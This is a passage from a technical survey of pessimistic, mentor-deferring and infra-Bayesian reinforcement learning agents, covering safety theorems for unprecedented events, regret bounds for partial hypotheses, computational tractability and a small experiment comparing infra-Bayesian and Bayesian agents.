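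Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually falls below the mentor's by at most an arbitrarily small amount, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent keeps deferring as long as some plausible world model predicts that the mentor would do better. Deferring shows it what the mentor's way of acting leads to, so it either learns to do as well or finds that the prediction was false.

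The agent may also improve on the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. For any value of $\beta$, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

### Events that have never happened

The safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that the designers may be unable to describe, such as some unforeseen kind of accident. With probability at least

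$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or nobody does.

The proof uses an imaginary world $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, every observation has the same probability in both worlds, so the ratio of the worlds' weights stays at its starting value, $c_E$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays in the set. Any plan that causes $E$ immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan, or defers if every plan has a value of zero.

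How close $\beta$ must be to 1 depends on $c_E$. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, and $E$ takes 30 bits to describe, then $c_E$ is about one in a billion. With $w(\mu)=0.01$, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-13}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise the weight of the true world considerably, but it can't raise $c_E$, because nothing in that period distinguishes the two worlds. The designers therefore need some idea of how complicated the event could be, though they don't need to describe it.

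The theorems also require the true world and the mentor to be among the agent's models, and true rewards to stay above some positive number. For the safety theorem, the agent's class of models must contain every model that runs within certain time and memory limits, and checking for $E$ must fit within related limits. The performance results hold only in the long run, and a practical algorithm can carry out the calculation only for very simple classes.

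*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a rate of exploration for a related agent, which also yields to mentors and considers very general environments. The agent explores with a mentor for, on average, at most on the order of $T^{2/3}\log T$ of the first $T$ steps. Ignoring the constant factor, this is 14% of the first million steps and 2% of the first billion. The agent also yields whenever its estimate of the best achievable value falls to −1 or below, which happens only a constant number of times. The guarantee still depends on how much weight the prior gives to the true environment.

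### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reject the assumption that the truth is among the agent's models. They argue that an exact description of the physical world would be far too large for any agent that is part of it. Their hypotheses describe the world only partially. For example, a hypothesis might describe how a robot's arm moves quite precisely but specify very little about what the people in the room will do.

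A hypothesis $M$ assigns to each decision $a$ a closed, convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. It is true if, after every history, the actual distribution lies in $M(a)$. This distribution may depend on everything the agent has done and need not ever become fixed. Several hypotheses can be true at once.

The agent learns by acting. Its regret after $T$ rounds compares its total reward with what a true hypothesis guarantees:

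$$T\max_a\min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb E_p[r]\;-\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

If this regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average reward eventually reaches the level guaranteed by every true hypothesis, including the most favourable one. Regret against the best policy in hindsight is a stricter standard, but for some robust MDPs it grows exponentially with episode length.

The learner needs predictions that agree with the true hypotheses without being too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an option gives a reward of at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis but is too high. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's sets, and an additional pessimistic bettor profits when the predictions are too optimistic.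 The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. This prevents any bettor from winning indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error. The learner uses these predictions to choose decisions that either earn nearly enough reward or provide information about which hypotheses are false.

For robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and suitably bounded returns, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most of order

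$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, bringing the average regret below 0.1 takes about 20 million episodes if the constants are ignored. Halving it again takes four times as many. The previous bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, which would require eight times as many.

### Running time and first experiments

Appel and Kosoy do not provide an efficient algorithm, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give one for a special case in which decisions and outcomes are points in two balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the decision to the average outcome. The learner picks the decision with the best worst case among the kinds of outcome it has seen so far. This is optimistic because other kinds of outcome may be possible. When the average outcome no longer fits this collection,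 the learner adds it and chooses again. This happens only about $\log T$ times, and total regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Learning can be hard even when planning with a known hypothesis is easy. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether efficient learners exist for the wider framework.

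*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under sets of distributions. Appel and Kosoy also contributed to the theory. After an observation, the agent keeps a record of the value it would have had if something else had happened. This is meant to ensure that a plan that was best beforehand remains best afterwards. Recalculating the worst case at every step does not guarantee this.

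The main experiment has two options, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 option occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while an ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to them.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
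| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right expectations and far better than one with wrong expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to a regret of 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse option 99 times. The problems have no states that change from step to step. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

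They also test a problem in which the outcome depends on the agent's policy and not only on its action. An open box contains 1. A closed box contains 10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking the closed box alone earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so one box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy, but it knew the rules in advance. An analyst relying on a log could be badly misled. If the predictor is perfect and the logged agent always took both boxes, the closed box was always empty, and the analyst would conclude that taking it alone earns nothing, when it would earn 10.

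### What replaces the Markov property

In the epistemic POMDP, as the Ghosh studies define it, each candidate is an MDP over what the agent sees. The method therefore still assumes the Markov property, and it also needs a correct prior. If all the candidates for the left/right problem treat x as a state, they converge to the same misleading 0.8, and even an agent with perfect memory goes left. Candidates that allow hidden states or depend on history would avoid this.

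Cohen and Hutter's condition is weaker in principle, because the class of all computable models contains every MDP and POMDP with computable probabilities, as well as processes that are neither. The condition is harder to meet with a class small enough to compute with. Suppose an option gives a reward half the time, but the only two models in the class assign this probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7. After 100 trials with 50 rewards, the evidence favours 0.7 by about 800,000 to 1. At $\beta=0.95$ and with equal starting weights, the agent keeps only that model, so its worst-case estimate is 0.2 above the true probability. More data make the problem worse, as they did with aliased states.

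Appel and Kosoy's condition is weaker still. The hypothesis "pays at least 0.4" is true of this option, and would stay true if the probability varied between 0.4 and 1 depending on the past. For robust MDPs, their definition of a true hypothesis is the covering condition from the two-step example, except that the agent has to learn the sets instead of being given them. A hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true but guarantees nothing, so the learner's guarantee is only as good as that of the best true hypothesis in its class.

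The guarantee therefore depends on how the analyst divides up the problem. In a robust MDP that treats x as a state, a true hypothesis guarantees only the 0.5 for going left, as in the two-step example, so the learner can settle for that. If each whole episode counts as one decision, the hypothesis "going right earns at least 0.9" is true and does not involve x, and the same theory guarantees an average close to 0.9.

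Treating episodes as separate decisions also fails if one episode can damage the next. Suppose going left even once permanently closed the right-hand route. Going right would then earn nothing after some histories, so no true hypothesis could guarantee more than the 0.5 from going left. A learner that went left in its first episode would meet its target, although always going right would have earned 1 per episode. Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem would not rule out this mistake either, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over after the route has closed. Their safety theorem would imply that the mistake is unlikely if the mentor never goes left and $\beta$ is close enough to 1, because going left for the first time is an unprecedented event.
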